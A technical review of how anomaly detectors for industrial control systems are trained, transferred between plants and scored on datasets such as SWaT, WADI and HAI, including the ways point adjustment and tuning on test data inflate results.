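Moving a trained model to another plant is much harder than retraining the same method there, as a water tank makes clear. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, present GeCo, the detector that Sen and colleagues later tested on their solar and battery equipment. It works out from normal data how each reading follows from the readings one second earlier. For the first tank in SWaT it learned this equation:

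$$\hat{h}_t = h_{t-1} + 0.192\,q_{in} - 0.197\,q_{out} + 0.009$$

This is the tank equation with numbers filled in, where the level is in millimetres and the flows are in cubic metres an hour. The factor 0.192 implies a tank with an area of about 1.45 square metres:

$$\frac{1000}{3600 \times 0.192} \approx 1.45$$

This trained model would be useless at a plant whose tank has an area of 20 square metres. With an inflow of 2.5 cubic metres an hour and no outflow, it would predict that the level rises by nearly 50 mm in 100 seconds. The real rise would be 3.5 mm, so the detector would raise an alarm whenever the tank filled. If GeCo were trained on the new plant's data, it would learn a factor of about 0.014 and could work normally.

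Nearly all published tests across plants retrain the detector for each plant. In their 2024 study of deployment, Wolsing and colleagues write that the detectors proposed so far all need training for each site, and that trained models hardly transfer. Sherlock's third power grid is meant for testing such transfers, but the detector results published with the dataset come from a grid that has its own training data. Even at its own plant, a trained model has to cope with new conditions, because the plant changes over time.

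Kus and colleagues found that supervised detectors are seriously weak at detecting attack types absent from their training data. Retraining on normal data doesn't fix this. The detectors in the following tests train only on normal operation.

### Changes within a single dataset

An anomaly detector assumes that normal operation will look the same after training as it did before. Turrin, Erba and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets*, checked this for SWaT, WADI and BATADAL. For each sensor, they compared the training data with the normal rows of the test data, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

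$$D = \max_x \left| F_{train}(x) - F_{test}(x) \right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of readings at or below $x$. If a tank is below 700 mm for 40% of the training period and 65% of the test period, $D$ is at least 0.25. Turrin and colleagues treated a sensor as stable if $D$ was below 0.20. They also checked how many of the combinations of actuator states in the test file, such as "valve open, pump off", had already occurred in training.

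The table compares each dataset's original training file with its test file and, for SWaT, with later releases.

| Compared with the training file | Stable sensors | Actuator combinations seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, test file | 30 of 31 | 97% |
| WADI, attack file | 69 of 84 | 83% |
| SWaT, 2015 attack file | 6 of 25 | 53% |
| SWaT, June 2017 | 2 of 25 | almost none |
| SWaT, July 2019 attack hour | 1 of 25 | none |
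| SWaT, December 2019 attack hour | 2 of 25 | none |
| SWaT, 2020 | 0 of 25 | almost none |

Kravchik and Shabtai had also found BATADAL stable and SWaT changeable. Here, 19 of SWaT's 25 sensors failed the test even within the 2015 recording.

The after-effects of attacks probably explain much of this. Turrin and colleagues observed that the testbed stays unstable for a long time after an attack, even though the data from that period is labelled normal. $D$ can reach 0.20 only if at least 20% of the normal rows differ. In SWaT's attack file, that is about 22 hours, or an average of 37 minutes after each of the 36 attacks. Goh and colleagues saw one recovery take nearly two hours. The start-up of the empty plant matters less because it takes up only about 4% of the training file, so it can't change $D$ by much more than 0.04. The instability within the 2015 data may therefore come largely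 from how the dataset was recorded and labelled.

Nearly half of the actuator combinations in SWaT's attack file never occurred in the training data. Each combination counts once, whether it lasted a second while a valve was moving or a whole day. The attacks may also have produced some of these unseen combinations, since Turrin and colleagues describe removing attack rows only for the sensor comparison.

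A third test compared sensor readings within the same actuator combination. Only 10 of BATADAL's 31 sensors passed, 18 of WADI's 84, and none of SWaT's 25. One would expect a better match within a combination, because a tank should behave the same way whenever its valve is open and its pump is off. However, Turrin and colleagues averaged the distances over all shared combinations, including rare ones. Two samples of ten readings from the same distribution usually differ by more than 0.20, so rare combinations could have made stable sensors fail.

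#### From changed data to false alarms

Turrin and colleagues warn that unstable sensors could cause false alarms and suggest considering whether to remove them, but they didn't run a detector to count the alarms. On SWaT, following their advice could mean dropping 19 of the 25 sensors, which would make an attack that falsified one of those sensors much harder to detect.

A change in distribution doesn't have to cause false alarms. A tank that is full more often than before still obeys the tank equation, and its readings still lie within the old limits. GeCo raised only four false alarms on SWaT's attack file, which covers more than five days. A detector that learns how often each level occurs would be more likely to raise false alarms after such a change.

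New actuator combinations are harder to handle because the training data doesn't show how the sensors behave in them. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* proposes marking such cases as ambiguous instead of forcing a decision. This reflects the model's uncertainty better than an ordinary alarm, but somebody still has to find out whether the plant is under attack.

### Later recordings of the same plant

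Only two sensors in the attack-free 2017 recordings matched the 2015 training file, and none did in the attack-free 2020 recordings. After-effects of attacks can't explain these differences. Turrin and colleagues suggest that iTrust may have operated the plant differently in 2020 or that sensors had deteriorated. Only one sensor was stable between the 2017 and 2020 recordings, so a single change soon after 2015 wouldn't account for all the differences.

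The lack of shared actuator combinations is partly due to the data format. Turrin and colleagues report that later releases add a value, 2, for actuator states. A detector trained on the 2015 file could flag this value as an anomaly even if the valves and pumps behaved as before. By contrast, the 2017 and 2020 recordings share roughly a quarter of their combinations. The 2020 release also has 18 new sensors and six new actuators, which a model from 2015 would have to ignore.

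Anyone running an old model on these releases therefore needs to convert the actuator values first. Otherwise, the false alarms would reflect the change of format as well as any real change in the plant.

*Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) compares readings of the fourth-stage tank level from 2015 with readings from iTrust's 2020 security exercise. On the paper's scale, the average rose from 0.42 to 0.53 and the readings became more spread out. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, but a p-value doesn't measure the size of a change. With 100,000 independent readings in each sample, even a distance between them of less than 0.01 would be statistically significant. The shift in the average is more informative, although outside teams were attacking the plant during the exercise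 and may have caused part of it.

The most direct test would be to run a trained detector on the live plant for weeks and count its alarms. Researchers rarely do this and usually score detectors on recordings. The comparisons above show that SWaT's data changed over the years, but not how many false alarms a model from 2015 would raise today.

### Three SWaT detectors on WADI and HAI

There is more evidence on retraining detectors for other plants. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *IPAL*, examined 53 published detectors and found no fundamental reason why most of them should work only in the industry they were built for. They then wrote software that converts data from different protocols and datasets into a common format, so the same detector can run on all of them.

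They used it to retrain three detectors that had all been developed or tested on SWaT. Seq2Seq-NN is the neural network by Kim and colleagues that predicts the next reading. PASAD measures how far recent readings depart from the patterns in the training data. TABOR, by Lin and colleagues, learns how long a sensor usually rises or falls and which actuator states go with each movement. Wolsing and colleagues tested all three on the first stage of SWaT, the first stage of WADI and HAI's boiler:

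| Detector | SWaT: attacks found / false alarms | WADI: attacks found / false alarms | HAI: attacks found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq-NN | 10 / 17 | 8 / 6 | 2 / 5 |
| PASAD | 6 / 18 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 22 |
| TABOR | 9 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 35 / 23 |

Many of the attacks targeted other parts of the plants, so these figures are not detection rates. The false alarms were also counted over test periods of different lengths. Seq2Seq-NN raised about three a day on both SWaT and WADI, and TABOR raised none on either. By this measure, both detectors worked reasonably well on WADI, the second water plant.

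PASAD's F1 fell from 56% on SWaT to 7% on WADI. Part of this drop comes from a single 9.5-hour attack in SWaT. PASAD found 64% of SWaT's attack seconds, so it must have detected much of that attack, because all the others together make up only 37%. WADI's attacks lasted 11 minutes on average, so detecting one adds far less to F1. Wolsing and colleagues also reached their computing limits when they trained PASAD on WADI's larger file, which may have weakened the model. The result is therefore poor evidence that the two water plants themselves differ too much for PASAD.

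HAI was harder for all three detectors. TABOR made 35 detections, but its precision was 1.2% and its accuracy 27%. Together with its recall of 60%, these figures imply that its alarm was on about 74% of the time. An alarm switched on at random for that long would have covered about 74% of the attack seconds, so TABOR's 60% was worse than chance.

A real difference between the plants best explains this result. SWaT's first tank fills and drains in a regular cycle, which suits TABOR's model of rising and falling levels. HAI's boiler controllers adjust continuously, and Wolsing and colleagues describe the boiler's data as much noisier, with fewer clear repetitions. TABOR depends on a regularity that the boiler mostly lacks and that retraining can't create.

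Much of this would not show up in F1 scores alone. Seq2Seq-NN had an F1 of 7.3% on SWaT and 7.4% on HAI, although it detected ten attacks on SWaT and two on HAI. Its alarms were so short that they covered only about 4% of the attack seconds in both datasets.

#### Detectors for network data

Wolsing and colleagues also tried two network detectors on recordings that neither had been tested on before. One checks the time between similar messages, and the other checks their order. Both were almost perfect at detecting an attack that overloaded a power-grid network. On a second set of attacks, which altered, added or replayed grid messages, the order-based detector reached an F1 of 97%. The version of the timing detector that checks average intervals detected none of these attacks. Wolsing and colleagues attribute this failure to the small number of altered messages and the irregular timing of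 the grid's protocol.

The results were reversed for an attack that falsified data on its way to industrial controllers. The timing detector reached 99%, while the order-based detector found nothing because the messages still arrived in the usual order. The methods worked with new protocols, but success on one kind of attack didn't predict success on another.

In a final experiment, both network detectors and the three process detectors were trained on data from a partly simulated water-distribution testbed. TABOR found nine attacks without a false alarm, while Seq2Seq-NN found only two, neither of them a physical attack such as a pump breakdown. On WADI, Seq2Seq-NN had found twice as many attacks as TABOR. A ranking from one water plant may therefore be little help in choosing a detector for another.

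The scores for two of the network models leave out alarms that Wolsing and colleagues manually excluded because they considered them easy to avoid. The order-based model and a second version of the timing model initially raised alarms continuously, which the researchers traced to a message sequence missing from the training data and to a limit with no margin for error. An operator could probably fix both problems, but only after investigating the alarms.

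### GeCo on water plants, a boiler and a chemical process

GeCo provides the strongest evidence that a method can work at different plants after retraining. For each variable, it tries out equations with up to three other variables and keeps the one that best predicts the next reading. It then adds up the prediction errors over time:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + |x_t - \hat{x}_t| - \delta\right)$$

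The allowance $\delta$ covers errors in normal operation. GeCo raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds its highest training value multiplied by a safety factor. This lets it detect small, persistent errors, such as a sensor reading that drifts by a millimetre a second.

Wolsing and colleagues trained GeCo and five earlier detectors separately on four datasets. The table shows GeCo and four of the earlier detectors. Invariant, the method by Feng and colleagues, searches normal data for rules that always hold.

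| Detector: attacks found / false alarms | SWaT (36 attacks) | WADI (14) | HAI (50) | BATADAL (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 31 / 4 | 11 / 0 | 45 / 8 | 14 / 0 |
| Invariant | 31 / 182 | 6 / 2 | 25 / 12 | 14 / 865 |
| Seq2Seq-NN | 27 / 36 | 9 / 7 | 13 / 14 | 2 / 1 |
| TABOR | 20 / 27 | 8 / 3 | 23 / 4 | 2 / 2 |
| PASAD | 16 / 14 | 5 / 3 | 8 / 51 | 11 / 32 |

GeCo found at least 78% of the attacks in every dataset and raised few false alarms. The fifth detector, SIMPLE, which combines four basic checks, also worked on all four datasets. The others were much less consistent.

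The false-alarm counts can mislead, partly because the test periods differ in length. Invariant's 865 on BATADAL cover 261 days, or about three a day, whereas its 182 on SWaT amount to 35 a day. A long alarm also counts only once, and doesn't count as false if it overlaps an attack at any point. TABOR's four false alarms on HAI therefore understate how long its alarm was wrongly on. Its precision there was 4.8%, and if attacks make up about 2% of the test data, its alarm was on for nearly a fifth of the time.

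Stable data evidently didn't guarantee good detection. Turrin and colleagues considered BATADAL the most suitable of their three datasets and SWaT the most difficult, yet Seq2Seq-NN and TABOR each found only two attacks on BATADAL. Its hourly readings are a likely reason. A window of 100 readings, which Kim and colleagues used on SWaT, would span about four days on BATADAL, and the full year of training data gives a neural network fewer than 9,000 rows to learn from. The failure probably comes from using these methods on hourly data, not from anything unusual about the simulated town.

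Invariant's weak result on WADI has a different explanation. Its original publication reported detecting all of WADI's attacks, but Wolsing and colleagues' reproduction detected only 43%. Both used the same method on the same plant, so the difference must come from the implementation, settings, data preparation or scoring. Without the original result, readers might have concluded that Invariant doesn't suit WADI.

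#### A new process with default settings

The four datasets are not a fully independent test of GeCo. Its developers knew the datasets when they designed it, and they set two alarm parameters separately for each one. The safety factor was 8.02 for HAI and 1.3 to 1.4 for the other three. These values probably came from a search that scored random settings against the test attacks. An operator at a new plant would have no attacks to score settings against.

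A fifth test avoids the second problem. Wolsing and colleagues applied GeCo, with default settings, to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 variables. After training on 5.5 hours of data, GeCo detected all five attacks immediately and raised no false alarms in a 6.7-hour test. The result is encouraging for a method with no built-in chemical knowledge. Still, with only five attacks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 48% to 100%, and zero false alarms in 6.7 hours is compatible with a true rate of up to ten a day.

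GeCo's two perfect results, on BATADAL and on the chemical process, both come from simulations. Simulated plants follow equations by design, which suits a detector that looks for equations. GeCo's frequent false alarms on Sen and colleagues' real equipment may therefore have come partly from physics that was harder to model, not only from the short training run.

Wolsing concludes in the 2026 dissertation that intrusion detection can be adapted to different industrial domains. The evidence supports this for some methods after retraining. However, most of that evidence comes from overlapping teams that use the same software, and their own detector performed best in the largest comparison. Independent tests of GeCo on plants its developers had never seen would be more convincing.

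### What retraining requires

Retraining needs normal data, computing time and suitable settings. Normal data is the easiest of these to get. In their 2024 study, Wolsing and colleagues reduced the training data for Invariant, TABOR, Seq2Seq-NN and MinMax, which raises an alarm when a reading leaves its usual range. On SWaT and BATADAL, all four came close to their best F1 with about half of the data, which for SWaT is less than three days. On WADI, MinMax needed only about a fifth of the data, but Invariant needed nearly all of it.

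Performance often dropped suddenly when the training data became too short. Wolsing and colleagues suspect that the absence of a single event from the data caused much of the drop. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of whether the training data is sufficient, because a short recording that includes a rare but normal event may be better than a long one without it. On SWaT, some of the sudden drops may also reflect the loss of the 9.5-hour attack, which dominates F1.

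These amounts apply to test periods with operating conditions similar to those in the training data. GeCo's F1 fell by only 0.002 when it trained on a tenth of BATADAL's year of data, but that year has no real seasonal variation. Training on five weeks of winter data would be much riskier at a plant where demand doubles in summer.

Real training data may also contain attacks that nobody noticed. GeCo's F1 fell by an average of four percentage points across the four datasets when Wolsing and colleagues added two attacks to its training data, so slight contamination does not necessarily ruin the model.

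Computing time is a bigger obstacle for GeCo. Training took 15 hours on SWaT and 47 days on WADI, on a machine running 128 parallel threads. The number of equations to test grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of variables. A plant with 1,000 variables, compared with the 122 used from WADI, would need about 4,500 times as many tests:

$$\left(\frac{1000}{122}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}500$$

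At the same speed, training would take more than 500 years. Engineers could shorten this drastically by specifying which variables are physically close to each other, as GeCo's makers suggest, but GeCo would then need expert knowledge, which it currently doesn't. So GeCo's success on small plants doesn't show that it can be retrained for a large one in its present form.

#### Settings tuned on another dataset

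Some detectors are difficult to configure because operators have no attacks to tune them on. Operators could instead reuse settings that worked elsewhere. To test this, Wolsing and colleagues tried up to 10,000 random settings for each of the four detectors on SWaT, WADI and BATADAL, then looked up how the ten best settings from one dataset performed on the others.

On average, the borrowed settings scored 0.18 below the best achievable F1 and did no better than randomly chosen ones. Some transfers helped a little. Invariant's best settings from SWaT reached an F1 of about 0.35 on WADI, compared with 0.25 for a typical random setting and 0.50 for the best. TABOR's settings from WADI reached only 0.23 on SWaT, where 0.79 was possible.

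The experiment may underestimate how well settings transfer. If the random search on the second dataset hadn't tried the combination being transferred, Wolsing and colleagues used the closest one it had tried. TABOR has seven settings, and 10,000 random combinations cover them about as densely as a grid with fewer than four values for each. The closest combination could therefore be quite different from the transferred one. This problem hardly affects MinMax, which has only two settings.

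The results within each dataset are more reliable and more useful to an operator. On SWaT, the best F1 was 0.82 for MinMax and 0.79 for TABOR, so a paper reporting only best scores would make the two look almost equal. With a typical random setting, MinMax still reached 0.80, but TABOR reached only 0.15.

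## What a high score on these datasets shows

Settings are only one of the choices behind a published score. The choice of metric can matter just as much.

### Two detectors over 25 time points

Wolsing shows this with an invented recording of 25 time points, in which two attacks cover nine points. Detectors A and B both find the first attack and miss the second.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
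| True positives | 2 | 4 |
| False positives | 2 | 3 |
| False negatives | 7 | 5 |
| True negatives | 14 | 13 |
| Precision | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Recall | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| F1 | 30.8% | 50.0% |
| Attacks found | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| False alarms | 1 | 1 |

B has the higher F1 because its alarm covers more of the first attack. The alarm also starts earlier, which an operator would value. But F1 weights every correctly flagged point equally, including one near the end of an attack that the operator already knows about.

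A detector that raised an alarm at all 25 points would beat both of them:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 9}{2 \times 9 + 16} \approx 52.9\%$$

### Counting attacks, false alarms and delay

Time-aware metrics treat each attack and each alarm as an interval. The simplest count the attacks found and the false alarms, as in the comparison of GeCo with earlier detectors. Wolsing counts each false alarm once because someone has to investigate it whether it lasts one second or ten. Another time-aware metric is detection delay, which was part of the scoring in the BATADAL competition.

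These counts are closer to what an operator cares about, but on their own they can make a useless detector look good. The permanent alarm in the 25-point example detects both attacks without delay and has no false alarms, because its single alarm overlaps an attack. The counts therefore need to be reported with another measure, such as the total time the alarm was wrongly on.

The eTaPR metric, which HAI's makers recommend, combines several of these ideas. Its recall weights short and long attacks equally, and its precision gives less and less credit as an alarm goes on. Detector A's F1 under eTaPR is 42.5% and B's is 48.9%, so the gap between them shrinks from 19 points to about six.

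Affiliation metrics measure how far each alarm is from the nearest attack and compare that distance with the distance expected from random alarms. An affiliation F1 of 70% may mean very little, because random scores can come close to it. In a benchmark from *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), random scores reached an affiliation F1 of 69% on SWaT and 66% on WADI, while their ordinary F1 was 8% and 3%. Randomly placed alarms have an affiliation precision of about 50% by design. If there are enough of them, one lies close to every attack, so recall approaches 100% and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, approaches 67%. On SWaT, a convolutional neural network in the same benchmark beat the random scores on ordinary F1, with 42%, but had an affiliation F1 of only 12%.

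### How one second of alarm can count as three hours

Point adjustment is a much more generous way of scoring. If a detector raises an alarm at any point during an attack, the researcher marks every point of that attack as detected before calculating precision, recall and F1. This is reasonable in that one alarm may be enough to alert an operator, but the adjustment multiplies the correct alarms and leaves the false ones unchanged.

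Take one day of data, recorded every second, with a single attack lasting three hours. The attack has 10,800 points and the rest of the day has 75,600. A useless detector flags each second at random with a probability of 0.1%. The chance that it hits an attack of $n$ seconds at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

which is 99.998% for the three-hour attack. On average, the scores look like this:

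| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 11 | 10,800 |
| False positives | 76 | 76 |
| False negatives | 10,789 | 0 |
| Precision | 13% | 99% |
| Recall | 0.1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.2% | 99.6% |

The operator of this plant would get a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

SWaT is especially vulnerable because of its 9.5-hour attack. A detector that raised an alarm for one second of that attack, and stayed silent for the rest of the five days, would have an adjusted F1 of 77%:

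$$\frac{2 \times 34{,}200}{2 \times 34{,}200 + 20{,}421} \approx 0.77$$

#### Random scores on SWaT and WADI

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) found that random anomaly scores reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who developed Seq2Seq-NN.) Without the adjustment, F1 was 0.216 and 0.109, almost exactly what a permanent alarm would get on each dataset. WADI's attacks are much shorter than three hours, but random alarms are still likely to hit them. A detector that flags one second in 200 at random has a 96% chance of hitting an 11-minute attack.

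In *Position*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeated the test and included seven published detectors for comparison. On SWaT, random alarms had an F1 of 0.963 after adjustment, higher than any of the seven. MERLIN, a method that searches for unusual stretches of data, scored 0.934, but its F1 without adjustment was 0.217, no better than an alarm that is always on.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. Kim, Choi and colleagues count a whole attack as detected only if the detector has flagged at least a chosen percentage of its points. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a variant in which the first alarm must come within a set time of the attack's start. The paper favours the composite F-score, which combines the share of attacks found with unadjusted precision. For the random detector above, that gives a recall of 100%, a precision of about 13% and a score of about 22%,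 which better reflects that most of its alarms are false.

#### Practice since 2025

In 2024 Sarfraz and colleagues complained that almost all recent deep-learning methods used point adjustment, often without clearly stating it. Some newer work avoids it. *RATFM* (2025), which proposes a detector built on a general time-series model, reports ordinary F1 instead because point adjustment often produces unrealistically high recall. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists vulnerability to random or scattered alarms as an often overlooked problem. These papers show that some researchers know of the criticism, but not how many have changed their practice. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, a 2026 conference paper, says it is still unclear which detection methods work best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

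### Four simple checks against complex detectors

Even a sound metric can't show whether a test was difficult. One way to find out is to run very simple detectors on the same data. *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?* (Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 publications on anomaly detectors tested on SWaT, WADI or HAI. Forty-four used neural networks, and none tested a simple method by itself.

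They then built four checks, each of which looks at one sensor or actuator at a time:

- MinMax raises an alarm when a value leaves the range seen in training.
- Gradient does so when a value rises or falls faster than before.
- Steadytime looks for a value that stays unchanged for an unusually short or long time.
- Histogram compares how often each value occurs within a time window.

Steadytime and Histogram apply only to variables with at most ten distinct values, such as the state of a valve. All four checks allow a margin of half the training range on either side:

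$$\text{lower limit} = \min - \frac{\max - \min}{2} \qquad \text{upper limit} = \max + \frac{\max - \min}{2}$$

If a tank's level stayed between 500 and 800 mm in training, MinMax raises an alarm only below 350 or above 950 mm. This crude rule ignores everything else in the plant, including whether the inlet valve is open.

On SWaT, the four simple checks together found 27 of the 36 attacks. Twelve complex detectors from earlier publications found between 13 and 32, with an average of 25.0, and four of them found more than the simple checks. The checks' lead of two attacks over the average is too small to prove them superior, but these results show no clear benefit from the added complexity.

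Wolsing and colleagues also ran three of the complex detectors themselves and repeated the comparison on WADI, HAI and WDT, a partly simulated water-distribution testbed:

| Share of attacks found / false alarms | Four checks | Seq2Seq-NN | TABOR | PASAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 75% / 23 | 72% / 37 | 67% / not reported | 44% / 14 |
| WADI | 64% / 9 | 57% / 6 | 29% / 0 | 14% / 3 |
| WDT | 22% / 3 | 4% / 3 | 18% / 0 | 12% / 2 |
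| HAI | 86% / 26 | 4% / 5 | 70% / 7 | 4% / 11 |

The comparison on WADI and HAI was probably unfair to the complex detectors. Their detection counts are the same as in the *IPAL* study, where these detectors monitored only part of each plant. They did better in the later comparison with GeCo, and the simple checks keep a large lead over those results on HAI but hardly any on WADI.

The results for the separate checks also show how misleading F1 can be. Gradient found the most attacks on SWaT, 25, but had an F1 of only 1%. Its alarm starts when a reading jumps and stops a moment later, so it covers almost none of the attack's duration. Steadytime found only 14 attacks but had an F1 of 81%. To reach its recall of 75%, it must have covered much of the 9.5-hour attack. An operator might still choose Steadytime because it had four false alarms to Gradient's 64, but the gap in F1 mainly reflects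 how long the alarms lasted during attacks.

### What deep models add to a linear one

Sarfraz and colleagues asked the same question about deep learning. Their most successful simple method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of variables that account for most of the variation in normal data. In the tank, for instance, the valve state and the inflow rise and fall together, so one combination can represent both. The detector rebuilds each row $x_t$ from the 30 most important combinations, which form the columns of a matrix $U$, and measures what is left over:

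$$e_t = x_t - UU^{\top}x_t$$

The anomaly score is the largest absolute value in $e_t$. If an attacker forces the valve open and falsifies the flow reading to zero, the reading no longer matches the valve position and the error grows. The method scores each row separately, without using data from a second earlier.

These are the F1 scores, without point adjustment, for PCA and two of the deep models, GDN and TranAD. GDN represents the relations between sensors as a graph, and TranAD uses a transformer, the type of network found in language models.

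| | SWaT | WADI, 127 variables | WADI, 112 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.833 | 0.501 | 0.655 |
| GDN | 0.810 | 0.347 | 0.571 |
| TranAD | 0.799 | 0.340 | 0.511 |

In a second experiment, Sarfraz and colleagues trained a one-layer linear model to imitate the output of each deep model, then used the copy as a detector. On SWaT, the copy of GDN scored 0.808 and the original 0.810, while the copy of TranAD scored 0.800 and the original 0.799. The deep models therefore needed little more than a linear rule to separate these attacks from normal operation.

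Three deep models, DAGMM, OmniAnomaly and USAD, had F1 scores of 0.770, 0.773 and 0.772 on SWaT. A detector that flagged the whole 9.5-hour attack and nothing else would score 0.77. The match doesn't prove that the three models missed the other attacks, but it means a respectable F1 on SWaT is very weak evidence that a detector found many different attacks.

PCA's lead on SWaT depends on how the detectors' errors are scaled. Sarfraz and colleagues tried up to three scaling methods for each detector and reported the best result. With scaling by the mean and standard deviation, PCA scored 0.833 and GDN 0.685, but with scaling by the median and interquartile range, PCA scored 0.756 and GDN 0.810. On the 112-variable version of WADI, PCA scored higher with all three methods, so its lead there is more convincing.

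A later benchmark, *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm*, also has mixed results. PCA had a lower F1 than a convolutional network on SWaT (35% against 42%) but a higher one on WADI (33% against 29%). PCA's 35% on SWaT is less than half the score that Sarfraz and colleagues report for it. Both teams used the same method, so most of the difference must come from how they prepared the data and set the threshold.

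### Easy attacks or adequate methods

The success of simple detectors may mean that the attacks in these datasets are unusually easy to find, or that simple methods are enough for such plants. Wolsing and colleagues leave the question open.

The recordings suggest that some attacks are easy to detect. Wolsing and colleagues plot SWaT attacks in which a level goes far outside its usual range, a valve stays in one position for hours, or a reading jumps in a way that is physically impossible for water. Their four checks look for exactly these patterns, partly because the researchers studied the attacks before designing the checks. An attacker who knew the plant and wanted to stay unnoticed might avoid such obvious changes. The detectors that Sarfraz and colleagues compared agreed with each other far more than with the labels. They tended to find the same attacks and miss the same ones, which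 is why Sarfraz and colleagues call the datasets both too hard and too easy. Such datasets have few attacks of medium difficulty, on which a better method could outperform others.

Simple detectors may also score well because they suit the task. Physical processes repeat themselves and stay within limits, so a simple rule can capture much of their normal behaviour. Real attacks aren't always subtle. Wolsing and colleagues cite an incident at a Florida water plant in which an intruder reportedly raised the sodium hydroxide setting about a hundredfold, which a range check would have caught. Simple checks also show the operator which sensor triggered the alarm. On SWaT, Gradient, one such check, correctly identified the attacked component in 21 of the 25 attacks it found.

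But the checks missed 78% of the attacks in WDT, some of which, such as network scans, had no effect on the process. In SWaT they missed nine attacks, including four that earlier studies had repeatedly reported as undetectable. Together, the twelve complex detectors found all but one of the attacks in SWaT, so complex methods may help detect the other five. Some of those detections could be coincidences, though, because twelve detectors combined produce many false alarms.

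A high score on the current datasets mostly shows that a detector can find large disturbances, which a simple range check can often find too. To test whether complex detectors do better than simple ones, researchers would need attacks that stay within the usual ranges and rates of change, repeated often enough to measure a detection rate. They would then have to test both kinds of detector with the same limit on false alarms. If the complex detectors found clearly more attacks, their complexity would be easier to justify.

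### The 2026 Aachen study

*On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026) describes an RWTH Aachen University team's attempts to build one detector for both network and process data. Help Net Security covered the short conference paper in *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*.

The team used process mining, which reconstructs a process from a sequence of labelled events. Water levels are continuous, so they first had to sort them into a few labelled bins, such as "low" and "high". They compared three ways of choosing the bins. Jenks and k-means both group similar values, while the quantile method puts the same number of readings into each bin.

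| | Jenks | k-means | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Precision | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| F1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Time-aware precision | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Time-aware recall | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Time-aware F1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The detector using quantiles scores highest on accuracy and both kinds of precision, but it detects almost no attacks. If recall is close to zero, an accuracy of 0.77 implies that about 23% of the data are attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be about as accurate. Help Net Security reports a different winner for each of accuracy, recall and the combined time-aware scores. The table doesn't fully support this, because k-means has the highest recall and ties with Jenks on time-aware F1. The main difference between the metrics is whether they rank quantiles above or below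 the other two methods.

Lenz and colleagues also tried a language model on SWaT, hoping to avoid choosing settings by hand. Monitoring the whole plant needed more than the 96 GB of graphics memory on their machine. They then gave the model one treatment stage at a time, and it raised an alarm almost constantly in every stage except the fifth, whose readings vary relatively little. An alarm that is almost always on would catch nearly every attack but be useless, and the operator couldn't tell why the model had raised it.

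Lenz and colleagues describe an early attempt and don't name the model or give its detection scores, so their result shows little about what a newer model or a different design could do. *InvarLLM* (2024) used a language model more narrowly, to propose physical rules for the plant, and then discarded the rules that didn't fit the recorded data. It reports 100% precision on SWaT and WADI, meaning no false alarms. This is much better than a constant alarm, but precision doesn't measure how many attacks a detector misses.

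*Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) pairs a language model with a simulated copy of the plant and tests them together on four SWaT attack scenarios, treating the later attacks as out of scope. Even if a detector found all four, a standard 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 40% to 100%.

### Tuning on the test attacks

Most anomaly detectors produce a score for each second, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. A researcher can try every threshold on the test file and report the best F1, but an operator can't because they have no test attacks. Sarfraz and colleagues reluctantly chose their thresholds this way to match the published work they were comparing, and Kim, Choi and colleagues criticise the practice.

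The same problem arises with every other setting. If a detector would find 70% of attacks in the long run, its detection rate on 36 attacks has a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points. If 20 versions of this detector had the same long-run rate and their results were independent, the best would on average score about 1.87 standard errors above that rate, or 84%. The extra 14 points are luck and would disappear on new attacks. Versions of one detector tend to catch the same attacks, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it grows with the number of versions tried.

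Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, measured how much this selection helps detectors with no skill. The tests used six general benchmarks, which don't include SWaT or WADI. A single random attempt reached 90% of the best real detector's affiliation F1 on at most 11% of the data series. The best of three attempts did so on a quarter of them, and the best of 41 on 98%. Metrics based on the precision-recall curve hardly changed, with one exception on a single benchmark, so they are a safer choice when a team has tried many versions.

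The area under that curve summarises performance over all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing one. Ranking detectors by this area instead of F1 can change their order. On SWaT, GDN's best area was 0.762 and PCA's was 0.744, although PCA had the higher F1.

Information from the test file can enter in less obvious ways. *RATFM* sets its threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations of the scores in the test data. This doesn't use the attack labels, but it does require the whole recording before the first alarm. It can even work against a good detector. Suppose one gives a score of 10 during every attack in SWaT and 0 at all other times. Attacks make up 12% of the file, so the threshold would be

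$$1.2 + 3 \times 3.25 \approx 10.95$$

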